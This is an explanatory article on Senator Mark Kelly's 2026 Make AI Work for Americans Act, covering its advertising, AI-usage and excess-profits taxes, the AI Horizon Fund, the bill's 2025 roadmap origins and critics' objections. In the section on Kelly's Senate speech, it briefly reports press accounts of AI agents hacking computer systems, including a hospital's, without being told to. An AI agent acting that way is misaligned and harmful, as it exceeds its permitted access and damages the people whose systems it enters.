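# The Make AI Work for Americans Act: Senator Mark Kelly's bill to tax technology companies and aid workers

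## What is the Make AI Work for Americans Act?

The Make AI Work for Americans Act is a United States Senate bill that would tax large technology companies and spend the money on workers whose jobs artificial intelligence (AI) changes or eliminates. Mark Kelly, a Democratic senator from Arizona, introduced it on 24 September 2026. It had no co-sponsors (senators who formally add their names to a colleague's bill) a day later, according to Roll Call's *Tech taxes would drive Kelly’s labor-focused ‘AI Horizon Fund’* (2026). Its number is S.5518, according to the invitation to Economic Dignity Lab and Washington Center for Equitable Growth's *Policies to Put Workers First in the AI Era* (2026), a discussion with Kelly. Roll Call did not name the committee that received the bill, but it was very probably the Committee on Finance, because the Senate's rules send tax measures there and it also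 handles unemployment benefits.

Nobody yet knows how many jobs AI will eliminate. Writing about the bill in the Kleinman Center for Energy Policy's *Supporting Workers in an AI World* (2026), the economist Heather Boushey saw no consensus on how AI will affect workers, but a clear prospect that it will change who works and how. In an August 2026 Gallup survey that Roll Call cites, 27 percent of respondents feared that technology could soon make their job obsolete. Kelly argues for acting before the effects are known, partly on grounds of fairness. Two days before introducing the bill, he told the Senate that AI companies are getting rich from a technology trained on humanity's accumulated research and work. *Mark Kelly announces plan for AI regulation* (O'Sullivan, 2026) reports his conclusion that these companies should give some of that wealth back by investing in American workers.

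### The design in brief

The bill would create three taxes. A digital advertising tax would apply to large companies' revenue from online advertising, an AI-usage tax would apply to the use of AI, measured by the amount of data generated, and an excess-profits tax would apply to AI companies' profits above a level treated as normal. The proceeds would go into a new federal account, the AI Horizon Fund, which Kelly first proposed in September 2025 in a policy roadmap called AI for America. Congress would start the fund with $30 billion from the Treasury so that programs could begin before much tax money arrived, and the fund would repay that sum over time.

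| Part of the bill | What it would do |
|---|---|
| Three taxes | Tax digital advertising revenue, AI usage and AI companies' excess profits |
| AI Horizon Fund | Receive the taxes and pay for worker programs |
| Starting money | Appropriate $30 billion, which the fund would repay to the Treasury |
| Paid service jobs | Give grants for paid service that leads into careers relying on human judgment, trust and physical presence |
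| Training | Support AI literacy, apprenticeships and retraining in mid-career |
| Small business | Support entrepreneurship and small-business programs |
| Unemployment benefits | Replace at least 75 percent of lost wages for 26 weeks |
| Council | Oversee the fund, with AI experts from labor, higher education and workforce development among its members |

Most of these entries are based on Roll Call's summary. The training entry is based on Senator Mark Kelly's *Make AI Work for Americans Act* (2026), a collection of supporters' statements with the same title as the bill. In it, Arizona State University president Michael Crow mentions AI literacy, workforce training and the needs of mid-career workers, and a Teamsters local in Arizona praises the bill's support for apprenticeships.

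Press descriptions differ on whether the fund would pay for infrastructure. O'Sullivan, reporting for the Phoenix radio station KTAR the day before the bill was introduced, wrote that companies would contribute some of their profits toward worker training and infrastructure for growing power and water needs. Roll Call places the energy proposals in Kelly's broader AI plan and lists no infrastructure program in the bill. Roll Call's account is safer to rely on because its reporter quoted the bill text, but that text also names "community benefits" among the fund's purposes, which could be broad enough to include infrastructure. O'Sullivan's phrase "some of their profits" also leaves out two of the three things the bill would tax, advertising revenue and AI usage. A company could owe tax on either while losing money.

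### The sponsor

Kelly flew combat missions in the 1991 Gulf War as a Navy pilot and later flew on the space shuttle four times as a NASA astronaut, twice as commander. Arizona voters elected him to the Senate in a 2020 special election for John McCain's former seat, and to a full term in 2022. Roll Call describes him as "a much-discussed 2028 presidential hopeful" and notes that Democrats have not yet agreed on a single plan for AI's economic effects. The bill therefore also gives an early indication of where one possible candidate stands on the issue.

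Kelly sits on the Armed Services and Intelligence committees, among others. Those two seats may give him some influence over military and intelligence uses of AI, but neither committee writes tax law, so the bill first needs the support of colleagues on another committee.

### Terms a reader needs

Language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, read and write text in *tokens*, small pieces that are often parts of words. In English, a token averages roughly three-quarters of a word, so a 750-word letter comes to about 1,000 tokens. AI companies usually charge business customers per million tokens, so they already keep the count that a usage tax would need. Roll Call describes Kelly's tax as one on AI usage "based on generated data". Tokens are the obvious unit for measuring text, but the choice is less obvious for pictures and video.

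An *excise tax* is a tax on a particular product or activity, such as gasoline, cigarettes or airline tickets, while an income tax falls on what a person or company earns overall. A charge on each token would be an excise tax, and Kelly is not the only one to consider something like it. *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs* (Osmonbekov, 2026) describes a separate proposal for an excise tax on tokens that would fund housing construction, infrastructure, child care and elder care.

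Ramzanali (2026) points out in *34 Ways to Tax AI* that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI pay no federal corporate income tax because they are not profitable. Unprofitable companies like these would owe a tax on usage but not one on excess profits, however fast their sales grew. Kelly's bill combines the two approaches, so a loss-making AI laboratory and a profitable advertising company could owe quite different mixes of tax.

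In federal budgeting, a *trust fund* is an account, such as Social Security's, whose income the law sets aside for stated purposes. Congress can change the purposes or the income by passing another law, so the money is less protected than the name suggests. The closest precedent for the AI Horizon Fund may be the Black Lung Disability Trust Fund, which dates from 1978. It uses an excise tax on coal to pay benefits to miners with black lung disease, so that the industry bears the cost of a harm to its own workers. The tax has repeatedly raised too little, and the fund has had to borrow from the Treasury to keep paying benefits. The AI Horizon Fund would start out owing the Treasury $30 billion, and whether it could repay would depend on how much its three taxes raised.

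*Unemployment insurance* is the joint federal and state system that pays temporary benefits to people who lose their jobs. States set the amounts within federal rules, and most pay for up to 26 weeks, though some stop sooner. Employers finance the system through payroll taxes, so if AI replaced workers on a large scale, claims would rise while the payrolls that fund the benefits shrank. Ramzanali made a similar point about federal taxes as a whole, noting that about three-quarters of the revenue comes from taxes on labor. Paying for higher benefits with taxes on technology companies would make the system less dependent on payrolls.

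The *wage replacement rate* is the benefit as a share of the worker's previous wage. Someone who earned $1,000 a week and now receives $450 has a replacement rate of 45 percent. Kelly's 75 percent minimum would raise the benefit to $750, an extra $300 a week, or $7,800 over 26 weeks. States cap the weekly benefit, so high earners often have a much lower replacement rate than low earners. People whose benefits are capped would gain the most from a 75 percent minimum if it applied to them in full.

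Higher benefits would not help a graduate who cannot find a first job, because unemployment insurance requires a recent work record. The paid service jobs address that gap. Gene Sperling, who directed the National Economic Council under Presidents Clinton and Obama, argued in Senator Mark Kelly's collection of statements that national service could give entry-level workers "squeezed out by AI" a chance to gain experience and judgment.

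### A bill is not a law

Any senator can introduce a bill, whether or not other members support it. To become law, a bill normally has to get through committee, pass the Senate and the House of Representatives in identical form, and be signed by the president. Congress can override a veto with a two-thirds vote in each chamber. Most bills never leave committee. This bill's three taxes and its benefits for workers will take effect only if it becomes law.

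If the bill has not passed when the present Congress ends on 3 January 2027, it will lapse. Kelly or another member would then have to reintroduce it under a new number, and the text could change. The bill is also competing for attention with similar proposals. CBS News' *As AI layoff fears mount, lawmakers weigh a bigger safety net* (2026) described a trend by late October of members of Congress introducing bills to protect workers from AI-related disruption. One of these, from Senator Ron Wyden of Oregon, would double the length of unemployment benefits to 52 weeks if the jobless rate jumped.

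### The documents and the missing estimate

Boushey's article links to the bill text on Kelly's Senate website. Where descriptions of the bill conflict, the text takes precedence because it alone would have legal force. Kelly's office has also published material meant to persuade people to support the bill. The announcement, Senator Mark Kelly's *Kelly Introduces Bill to Make Sure Big Tech Pays Fair Share* (2026), presents the bill as a way to make the companies that benefit most from AI invest in American workers. Statements from supporters, including union leaders, former officials and Arizona politicians, came out the same day. A second release, carried by Targeted News Service, announced support from academics and AI researchers on 25 September.

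Roll Call asked Kelly's office how much the taxes would raise each year and received no immediate reply. Sperling praised the bill's "admirably detailed revenue proposals" but gave no figure. The Joint Committee on Taxation produces Congress's official estimates of how much tax bills would raise, and the Congressional Budget Office estimates spending. The budget office has to prepare an estimate only after a full committee approves a bill, and many bills never receive an estimate.

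The fund's starting $30 billion is the only large sum with a figure attached. If all of it went to higher unemployment benefits, it would cover the increase for the worker above, $7,800 over 26 weeks, for about 3.8 million people. Around five million Americans begin drawing unemployment benefits in an ordinary year. Most of them find work before 26 weeks are up, so the money would help more people than that, but it would also have to pay for training, service jobs and small-business support. Roll Call's summary does not limit the higher benefits to people who lost their jobs because of AI. If everyone on unemployment insurance received them, the starting money might last a year or two, and after that the programs would depend on three taxes whose revenue is unknown.

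## How did Kelly's 2025 AI plan become this bill?

In September 2025, Kelly published a policy paper of about twenty pages that called for an AI Horizon Fund but left open how companies would pay into it. When he introduced the bill a year later, he had settled on three taxes and dropped most of the paper's proposals on electricity, water and AI safety.

### The roadmap of September 2025

Senator Mark Kelly's *AI for America*, the roadmap his office published on 17 September 2025, has four parts: the fund, workers, infrastructure for data centers, and public trust in AI. Of its sixteen numbered recommendations, eight concern infrastructure, six concern workers, and two concern the fund. The part on public trust has no numbered recommendations, only some suggestions and a list of questions.

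Kelly argued that few of Washington's many AI plans explained who would pay for them. He wanted the leading AI companies to pay, partly because they stand to gain the most. They also place heavy demands on the power grid and water supplies, and he did not want families and small businesses to cover those costs through their utility bills. He also argued that the companies' money would help maintain the skilled workforce, reliable electricity and public goodwill that their growth depends on.

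The roadmap lists three possible bases for the payments: large-scale use of public resources such as power, water and land; profits from AI-powered digital advertising tools; and "AI-based revenue windfalls". Kelly called the list a starting point for conversation. He also suggested launching the fund partly with money from federal programs that were no longer useful. The fund's spending would be mandatory, so Congress would not have to approve it again each year.

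For workers, Kelly favored training through union apprenticeships, community colleges and partnerships with employers. He cited a ten-day course at Arizona's Maricopa Community Colleges that prepares people for semiconductor jobs. He wanted common standards for such courses, so that an employer in Georgia would trust a certificate from Arizona. Workers would get earlier warning of job losses, and those who lost their jobs would get an "AI economic adjustment program" with more generous unemployment insurance. Kelly meant this program to improve on Trade Adjustment Assistance, a federal program for workers who lost jobs to foreign competition. He thought the older program had too little money and too often failed the people it served.

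The infrastructure part deals with data centers, the buildings whose computers train and run AI models. They used about 4 percent of the nation's electricity when Kelly wrote the plan, up from less than 2 percent in 2018, and he cited an estimate that the share could reach 12 percent by 2030. Utilities usually pay for new power plants and lines by raising rates for all their customers. Kelly wanted the companies that need the new equipment to pay for it, and data centers to support the grid with batteries and backup generators when demand peaks. Other recommendations cover nuclear and geothermal power, cooling systems that use less water, quicker permits and public reporting of energy and water use.

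Kelly was more tentative about safety. He suggested that government agencies could use money from the fund to help with red-teaming, in which testers try to get a model to do harm before the company releases it. Otherwise he mostly asked questions, including how armed forces should use AI on the battlefield, how to protect children, and who is accountable when AI causes real harm.

### A year of talks and smaller bills

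Kelly presented the roadmap the day it was released, at a Washington summit run by the news site Axios. According to Axios' *Mark Kelly*, he had consulted the industry beforehand, hoped for Republican support and expected to introduce legislation "eventually". He warned that China would take the lead in AI if the United States lacked the right framework. He also argued that technology companies need customers, and that people without jobs make poor ones.

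In the excerpts his office published as *ICYMI*, Kelly called the AI Horizon Fund a "partnership" to which companies would contribute. He offered the CHIPS and Science Act of 2022, which he helped negotiate, as an example of Congress investing successfully in an industry. The comparison is awkward because that law gives chipmakers money to build factories in the United States, while the fund would take money from AI companies.

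In January 2026, just after Microsoft promised to pay its share of electricity costs around its data centers, Kelly told Axios that such companies were realizing "they're going to have to chip in" (*Sen. Mark Kelly*, 2026). President Trump had also issued an executive order against state AI laws, and Kelly responded that Trump could work with him on national rules based on the roadmap.

Electricity was still central to the fund in March, when Kelly spoke at the Brookings Institution, a Washington research organization. *Kelly Outlines His Vision For AI Regulation* (Urbach, 2026) described the fund as money from data center companies to pay for electrical improvements and extra capacity. Trump had obtained a pledge from large technology companies to supply their own power, which Kelly had dismissed as a "handshake deal". Kelly said at Brookings that his legislation could help build the grid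 without raising homeowners' costs. Roll Call found no grid program in the bill he introduced six months later.

At Brookings, Kelly also cited estimates that "we could wind up with 12 million unemployed people" by 2030 or a couple of years later, MeriTalk reported. He added that nobody knows for sure what will happen. The roadmap uses the same number, from a 2023 McKinsey study, but for job transitions, as demand for labor grows in some fields and shrinks in others. A person who leaves a clerical job for one in health care makes a transition but may never be unemployed. In a labor force of about 170 million, 12 million unemployed people would mean a jobless rate of around 7 percent, a much worse outcome than the one in the roadmap.

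Better statistics would help settle such questions, and on these Kelly did find Republican partners. In June 2026 he introduced the AI DATA Act with Jim Banks and Todd Young, both of Indiana. As Senator Mark Kelly's *Kelly, Banks, Young Introduce Bipartisan Legislation to Track, Inform AI's Impact* explains, the bill would do three things:

- It would authorize and update three surveys by the Bureau of Labor Statistics, the government's main source of employment figures. One counts job openings, hires and layoffs, another measures how Americans spend their time, and the third follows the same people's careers over many years.
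- It would require the Census Bureau to ask businesses every quarter, for ten years, about their adoption of AI and its effects on their workforce.
- It would have the Labor and Commerce departments publish an annual report on AI and the workforce, also for ten years.

PolicyRisk, a website that tracks legislation, lists the bill as S.4742 and, as of June, had recorded no roll call votes on it. The bill would authorize "such sums as may be necessary", so Congress would still have to provide the money separately. In April, Kelly had already led a group of senators in asking the appropriations committees to fund this kind of research.

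The AI DATA Act would carry out part of the roadmap's last recommendation on workers. Its quarterly survey and annual report would be slower than the "real-time" reporting Kelly had wanted. Still, the AI Horizon Fund's managers would need such figures to decide which occupations to train people for. Erika McEntarfer, a former head of the Bureau of Labor Statistics, said in Kelly's release that the country spends billions on AI and "virtually nothing on measuring its impact" on workers.

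### The Senate speech of 22 September 2026

Kelly announced the Make AI Work for Americans Act in a Senate speech two days before he introduced it. According to the excerpts in Blog for Arizona's *In a Senate Floor Speech* (2026), he began with the space shuttle, where a catastrophic failure was always possible and the crew had to watch the data, ignore the noise and respond to alarms. He thought Washington was failing to respond to the alarms about AI. He said people in the industry were discussing a chance that AI "will kill us all by the end of the decade", while the White House lobbied against regulation and Trump called Americans' fears a hoax. By Kelly's account, House Speaker Mike Johnson considered Congress unqualified to write new rules and wanted to hold a summit at some point after a seven-week recess.

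The timing helps explain this emphasis. Roll Call noted that AI safety had drawn more public attention in the preceding weeks, after industry warnings and reports that AI agents had hacked computer systems without being told to.

Kelly then turned to the bill. He said that he did not want to abandon innovation and that AI could cure diseases and create new industries, but he did not expect corporations to help workers out of goodwill. He asked Congress to act at once. He closed by telling the Senate that nobody else would come to the rescue, so "it has to be us". His office put this appeal at the top of its announcement, which Targeted News Service carried.

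The bill fits the second half of the speech, about people who wake up wondering whether a machine will take their job that day. It does not address the fears in the first half, such as an AI agent breaking into a hospital's computers. Retraining workers would not prevent such an attack, and none of the provisions that Roll Call described would require a company to test a model before releasing it. The roadmap's red-teaming proposal would have suited that half of the speech better than anything in the bill.

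### What Kelly kept, changed and left out

The table compares the roadmap with the bill. The right-hand column relies mainly on Roll Call's summary and supporters' statements, so it may omit smaller provisions.

| Subject | Roadmap, September 2025 | Bill, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Payment by companies | A contribution, method undecided | Three taxes |
| Starting money | Possibly money from outdated federal programs | $30 billion from the Treasury, which the fund would repay |
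| Unemployment benefits | "More generous", no figure | At least 75 percent of lost wages for 26 weeks |
| Training | Apprenticeships, college courses, AI literacy | Much the same |
| Paid service jobs | None | Grants for service that leads to careers |
| Small business | A passing mention | Support programs |
| Oversight | General principles | A council with experts from labor, higher education and workforce development |
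| Grid, clean energy and water | Eight recommendations | No program |
| Safety testing | Red-teaming, with help from the fund | No program |
| Military use | An open question | No provision |

The bill's taxes only partly follow the roadmap's list. Kelly first considered taxing profits from AI-powered advertising tools, but the bill would tax revenue from digital advertising. Revenue is much easier to measure, because nobody has to work out how much of an advertising company's profit comes from AI. The change also loosens the tax's connection with AI, since a large company would presumably owe it even on an advertisement that didn't involve AI. Where the roadmap listed "windfalls", the bill would tax excess profits.

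The bill replaces the plan's charge for using power, water and land with a tax on AI usage. The two would overlap, because a model that produces more text or video generally uses more electricity. But if the tax counts only what models produce for users, it would not cover the electricity that companies use to train new models. A resource charge would also have given companies a direct reason to save power and water.

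Kelly's justification changed along with the taxes. In 2025 he mostly described the payments as an investment that would benefit the companies too. In the Senate speech he described them as giving back wealth drawn from humanity's knowledge. The roadmap only hinted at this idea, suggesting that decisions about how to finance the fund consider how AI development benefits from workers' labor. The newer argument gives a stronger reason to make companies pay, because it implies that they owe the money even if they gain nothing from paying it.

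Some of the missing subjects went into other bills. At the American AI Festival, Kelly previewed separate legislation to give communities a say in data center projects, according to Senator Mark Kelly's *ICYMI*. He complained there that companies make their plans first and tell residents afterward. His Senior Chatbot Protection Act, which he promoted in Senator Mark Kelly's *At Senate Aging Hearing, Kelly Highlights Legislation He Introduced*, addresses AI fraud against older people. A bill with Young would prepare the National Security Agency to detect attacks on American AI systems, and Senator Mark Kelly's *Kelly, Young Introduce Legislation to Protect American AI Innovation* traces it to the roadmap.

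On military use, Kelly told the Brookings audience he was working with colleagues on the next annual defense bill. The Pentagon was then in a dispute with the AI company Anthropic, which had refused to let its technology be used for mass surveillance of Americans or for autonomous lethal weapons. Kelly thought it reasonable for a contractor to set such limits, though MeriTalk quoted him as saying the speed of combat would sometimes require exceptions to human control of weapons.

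Splitting up the plan makes it less dependent on cooperation among several committee chairs, since different Senate committees handle taxes, energy and defense. But it also means the fund no longer addresses the electricity costs that Kelly had spent much of the year talking about.

### Do the objections to the roadmap still apply?

The most common complaint in 2025 was that the plan was vague. A lobbyist told Roll Call (*AI rush prompts raft of guardrail proposals*, 2025) that the fund was "not a fully baked idea" and asked how anyone could measure social destruction in order to tax it. Mark Muro, a Brookings researcher who supported paying for job programs from AI profits, agreed that it was unclear how the fund would work. The bill largely meets this objection because it would tax advertising revenue, usage and profits, which companies can count, rather than harm. As a result, companies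 could owe the same tax even if their products displace very different numbers of workers.

It was also unclear whether there were any profits to share. In *Mark Kelly's government-heavy approach to AI*, the Arizona political columnist Robert Robb pointed out that AI developers were far from profitable and that OpenAI did not expect to make money until near the end of the decade. He also doubted that the chipmaker Nvidia would keep its lead. Even the press clippings in Senator Mark Kelly's *In the News* include a remark by the news site Puck that few large technology companies other than chipmakers were earning profits from AI. The usage tax avoids this problem.

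But that strengthens another of Robb's objections. He argued that AI companies reinvest whatever they earn in research, so an additional tax would reduce investment and help China. A company with no profits would have to pay a usage tax out of what it raises from investors or charges its customers. Kelly replies that the United States cannot stay ahead without trained workers and public support, which also cost money. Who is right depends largely on the size of the taxes and how well the fund spends the proceeds.

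Robb thought the federal government had a "lousy track record" in training workers because officials cannot predict which jobs companies will need to fill. Kelly blamed past failures mainly on a lack of money. The bill still depends on training, so this disagreement remains. In the 2025 Roll Call article, Muro said one reason for public involvement is that a single firm finds it hard to justify paying for skills, which leaves much of the work to community colleges and local universities. Robb also complained that Kelly had not explained who would decide how to spend the fund's money. The council in the bill partly addresses this complaint.

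Robb's criticism of higher unemployment benefits applies more to the bill than to the roadmap. He warned that higher benefits for everyone make a labor market less flexible, as he believed they had in parts of Western Europe, but he was open to a larger safety net if AI destroyed jobs much faster than it created them. The roadmap proposed higher benefits as part of a program for workers displaced by AI. The bill's 75 percent minimum may apply to all claimants, even if AI eliminates few jobs.

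Robb was most disturbed by Kelly's wish for employers to consult workers and unions about how and when they use AI. He expected the largest economic gains to come from ordinary companies adopting AI, and he thought anything that slowed them down would reduce those gains. This is a fair concern about a legal requirement to consult, especially one that let unions delay a decision, but Kelly's wording was milder than Robb suggested. The roadmap refers to incentives for collaboration and does not propose giving unions a veto. Kelly argued that workers would trust AI tools more if they had a say in them, and that union bargaining would help spread the gains from higher productivity.

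The objection applies less clearly to the bill. In Senator Mark Kelly's *Leaders and Stakeholders Support for the Make AI Work for Americans Act* (2026), Teamsters president Sean O'Brien praised the bill for putting working people "at the table for responsible implementation". That could mean that companies would consult workers, or only that labor would have a place on the fund's council. Roll Call mentioned the council but no duty on employers.

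The Reason Foundation, a libertarian research organization, saw the roadmap as a change of strategy for the whole Democratic Party. Its *Democrats pivot on AI* contrasts the roadmap with President Biden's 2023 executive order, which emphasized safety, and suggests that setbacks for AI regulation in Colorado and California had pushed Democrats toward taxing the industry and redistributing the money. That description fits the new bill even better than the roadmap, because the bill keeps little besides the taxes and the spending on workers. It has fit Kelly's own politics less well, since he used the Senate speech to attack the White House for opposing regulation and has pursued safety rules in other bills.

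Reason's criticism of the infrastructure proposals has little bearing on the bill. It argued that state regulation of utilities, more than a shortage of money, was keeping the grid from adapting to data centers, and that federal financing would shift risk to taxpayers. Reason conceded that Kelly's fund had a precedent. Telephone companies have long had to pay into the Universal Service Fund, which subsidizes phone and internet service in rural and other underserved areas. But it still worried that an industry tax could grow too large and pay for programs of doubtful value.

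Cody Venzke of the American Civil Liberties Union had a different complaint. In an article carried by ArcaMax, he said there was no "really robust view" of how to keep AI from discriminating in banking, education, employment and housing. The omission matters in a bill about work because someone could complete a course paid for by the fund and then be turned down for a job by an employer's biased screening software. Roll Call's summary includes no provision that would prevent this.

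## Which companies would pay, and how would the three taxes work?

Kelly wants the money to come from the companies "benefiting the most" from AI, according to his announcement. Roll Call reported what each of the three taxes would apply to, but not the rates, exemptions, start dates or how large a company must be to owe anything. Sperling's praise for the bill's detailed revenue proposals suggests that the bill specifies many of these details. The Congressional Research Service, which studies legislation for members of Congress, had analyzed the fund by 13 October, according to Targeted News Service. Without the rates, dollar amounts for particular companies can only be illustrations, but what is taxed determines a good deal about who would pay.

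O'Sullivan's list of "Big Tech" companies is a poor guide to who would pay. It gives Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI, Microsoft, Alphabet and Meta as examples. The list is a journalist's explanation, not the bill's definition, and it leaves out Amazon, a very large seller of online advertising, and Nvidia, whose chips have made it one of the most profitable companies in the world.

### Digital advertising

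The advertising tax is the simplest of the three. It would apply to revenue, the money a company takes in before subtracting costs. For example, if a company sold $10 billion of online advertising and spent $9 billion doing so, it would owe $500 million under a 5 percent tax, half of its profit. A rival with the same sales and a profit of $4 billion would also owe $500 million.

Roll Call's phrase "the largest technology companies" implies a size threshold, and other advertising taxes show that what a company owes depends heavily on how the threshold works. Representative Jake Auchincloss' *Congressman Auchincloss introduces the Education Not Endless Scrolling Act* (2025) describes a House bill with a 50 percent tax on digital advertising revenue above $2.5 billion. A company with $2.6 billion of such revenue would owe $50 million, and one with $10 billion would owe $3.75 billion. Maryland,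 which passed the first state tax on digital advertising in 2021, sets the rate by a company's worldwide revenue, from 2.5 percent for companies above $100 million to 10 percent for those above $15 billion. The rate applies to all of the company's digital advertising revenue in the state, so a company that crosses a threshold pays more on every dollar.

Alphabet sold about $265 billion of advertising worldwide in 2024, Meta about $161 billion and Amazon about $56 billion, so all three would owe the tax under almost any threshold. Microsoft sells much less but would probably owe it too. Snap and Pinterest, with total revenue of about $5.4 billion and $3.6 billion that year, would owe it under Auchincloss's threshold but not under one of $10 billion. Among the AI developers, xAI owns the social network X, which sells advertising, and OpenAI began testing advertisements in ChatGPT in early 2026.

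Which companies would pay the advertising tax depends almost as much on the definition of digital advertising as on the threshold. Most of Amazon's advertising revenue comes from sellers who pay to have their products shown first, so a definition limited to search engines and social media could exclude it. Commercials in streamed television are another borderline case. Maryland exempts broadcasters and news organizations from its digital advertising tax.

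The law has to specify whether the tax applies to money that a company collects and passes on. Google places advertisements on other companies' websites and gives those sites most of what the advertiser pays. If an advertiser spends $100 and Google keeps $32, a 5 percent tax on the full amount would take $5, or about 16 percent of Google's share. A tax on the share alone would take $1.60. The law also has to specify whether revenue from other countries counts. Meta earns more than half of its advertising revenue from users outside the United States and Canada, so a tax on worldwide sales would bring in more than twice as much from Meta as a tax on advertisements shown to Americans.

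### AI usage, in units of 10 kilobytes

The AI-usage tax has fewer precedents. According to Andrew Leahey (2026), a tax lawyer and Bloomberg Tax columnist, the bill taxes "computational processing" and defines a unit of it as 10 kilobytes of binary data. Leahey considers this an odd choice. His broader complaint is in the column's title, *Kelly's AI Tax Bill Struggles to Link Tech With Economic Harms*.

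Binary data is information stored as ones and zeros, which includes everything a computer holds. One byte can hold one letter of plain English text, and a kilobyte is 1,000 bytes, so a unit is about 10,000 characters, or roughly 1,900 words.

An English token averages about four characters, or four bytes. A million tokens of text therefore comes to about 4 megabytes, or 400 units, while a 2-megabyte picture comes to 200 units. Under this measure, the tax on a million tokens of text would be only twice the tax on that one picture.

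By a rough estimate, writing the million tokens would take about forty times as much computing as making the picture. A common rule of thumb is that a language model performs two arithmetic operations per token for each parameter it uses. Parameters are the adjustable numbers that make up the model. A model using 100 billion of them would need about 200 quadrillion operations to write the million tokens. FLUX.1, an image model with 12 billion parameters, divides a typical picture into about 4,000 patches. If it refines them all in 50 steps, the same rule gives about 5 quadrillion operations.

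File size is also a poor measure of human work. A person writing 1,000 words every working day would need about three years to produce a million tokens, or about 750,000 words, while an illustrator might finish the picture in a day. The jobs most exposed to language models also often involve very little text. If a chatbot replaced a customer service agent who handles 50 written conversations a day, and wrote 300 words in each, it would produce about 80 kilobytes a day, or eight units. Over 250 working days, that comes to 2,000 units, the same as ten pictures.

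This makes it hard to choose a rate. At one cent a unit, a company would owe $20 a year for replacing the agent and $2 for making one picture. At a dollar a unit, it would owe $2,000 a year for replacing the agent, which could pay for some retraining, but it would also owe $200 for the picture.

A flat charge per unit would also hit cheap models harder than expensive ones, relative to their prices. One cent per unit is $4 per million tokens. In late 2025, small models were available for about 40 cents per million tokens of output, while Anthropic charged $25 for Claude Opus 4.5. If sellers added the whole tax to their prices, such a small model would cost eleven times as much, and Opus would cost 16 percent more.

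### Is there an answer to Leahey?

A defender of the tax could reply that excise taxes usually rely on rough measures. A gasoline tax is charged per gallon, although a heavy truck damages the road far more per gallon than a car. Nobody can observe how many jobs a chatbot conversation eliminates, and a tax based on that number would lead to constant disputes.

Bytes also have an advantage over tokens. Each AI company designs its own tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, and two tokenizers can produce different counts for the same page. A company taxed by the token could therefore lower its tax by switching to longer tokens. Switching wouldn't change the number of bytes in the page, which a tax inspector could check without knowing anything about the model.

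How well this reply works depends on what the tax is for. Kelly argued in his Senate speech that the companies owe something for using humanity's knowledge, which doesn't require the tax to follow job losses. But Jon Shirley, a former president of Microsoft, backs the bill because he believes AI companies "should pay to fix the societal harms" they cause, according to Kelly's collection of statements. If that is the purpose, Leahey's objection is serious, because a tax that counts ten pictures the same as a year of customer service is not closely related to harm.

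The reply is also weaker for pictures than for text, because the size of a picture file depends on how a company stores it. Switching an image from one common format to another might shrink it from 2 megabytes to 300 kilobytes, cutting its tax from 200 units to 30, with hardly any visible difference. A chatbot asked for a chart could send a 200-kilobyte picture, or 2 kilobytes of code that the user's computer turns into the chart. Even text is not quite neutral, because a Hindi letter takes three bytes in the standard encoding and an English letter takes one, so a company could owe more for serving a Hindi speaker.

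Taxing the price instead of the bytes would avoid these difficulties. According to PolicyRisk's *AI Tax and Work Protection Act*, Representative Greg Casar's bill would put an excise tax on certain foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind chatbots, and tax tokens by their market value. But market value is hard to establish for the many AI services that companies give away. A tax on bytes would apply to a free AI summary at the top of search results as easily as to a paid service.

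### What counts as generated data?

Leahey's quotation refers to "processing" and Roll Call's summary to "generated data", a difference that could greatly change the amount of tax owed. Suppose a lawyer gives a model a 300-page contract and asks for a one-paragraph summary. The contract is about 800 kilobytes, or 80 units, and the summary is less than a tenth of a unit. If processing includes what the model reads, the tax would be about a thousand times higher than if only the output counts.

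Taken literally, "processing" could even include the model's parameters, which a computer has to read from memory to produce each token. For a large model, the parameters are hundreds of gigabytes of binary data. Counting them would give tens of millions of units for a single word, so Congress presumably does not intend that. Roll Call's wording supports the narrower reading, in which only output counts.

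Even then, there is the question of whether hidden reasoning counts. Many current models write long reasoning before they answer, and the user sees only the answer and perhaps a short summary of the reasoning. A 500-word answer is about 2.7 kilobytes, roughly a quarter of a unit. If the model first wrote 10,000 tokens of reasoning, that would add 40 kilobytes and make the total about sixteen times as large. The ordinary meaning of "generated data" would include the reasoning, because the model generates it in the same way as the answer and companies usually charge for both. A definition based on what the customer receives would exclude it.

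Leaving reasoning out of the tax would exempt much of the work done by AI agents, which may write millions of tokens of plans, searches and discarded attempts to produce a short piece of software. Taxing it would reward companies for training models that reason with less written text. Safety researchers read that text for signs that a model is misbehaving, so the tax could make models harder to supervise.

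The law would also need rules for AI that nobody sells. An AI company's own engineers may use its models to write code and run experiments. A bank may download an open-weight model, whose parameters are published for anyone to use, and run it on its own computers. The developer would have no record of how much text the model produced for the bank. Congress could make the bank pay, but that would extend the tax well beyond the technology industry. If Congress exempted the bank, large customers would have a reason to stop buying from American AI companies and run free models themselves.

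### Excess profits

Roll Call did not report how Kelly's bill defines the normal profit that this tax would exempt. During the Second World War, the United States taxed excess profits at rates of up to 95 percent, and companies could choose between two definitions of normal profit. One was based on their average profit from 1936 to 1939, and the other on a set return on the capital invested in the business.

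The choice of method would matter a great deal for some companies. Alphabet's profit was about $60 billion in 2022, the year OpenAI released ChatGPT, and about $100 billion in 2024. If the 2022 profit counted as normal, Alphabet's excess in 2024 would be $40 billion. If a 10 percent return on its shareholders' equity (assets minus debts) of about $325 billion counted as normal instead, the excess would be about $68 billion. The two methods give similar results for Nvidia because its profit rose from $4.4 billion to $72.9 billion in two years on relatively little capital. Its excess would be above $60 billion either way.

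The ordinary corporate income tax lets a company use past losses to reduce its taxable income in later years. If Kelly's tax did the same, loss-making developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic could be profitable for several years before they owed any excess-profits tax. Without such a rule, young companies would face a heavy tax if excess profits were defined by comparison with past profits. OpenAI has never had a profitable year, so all of its first annual profit would count as excess.

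Much of the money that developers lose ends up as revenue for their suppliers. Anthropic rents computing power from Google and Amazon, which are also among its investors. Suppose customers pay a developer $10 billion, and the developer pays a cloud company $15 billion for computing. The developer covers the difference with investors' money and reports a loss, while the cloud company and the chipmaker that supplies it may both report healthy profits. Ramzanali names Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia as the companies making large profits from AI infrastructure and from products that distribute AI.

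How much the tax raised would depend heavily on the definition of "AI firm". If the term covered only companies whose main business is developing models, the tax might raise almost nothing at first. If it also covered cloud companies and chipmakers, the tax could raise a great deal, but part of that revenue would come from profits that exist only because investors are paying the developers' bills. That part would fall quickly if investors stopped funding the developers.

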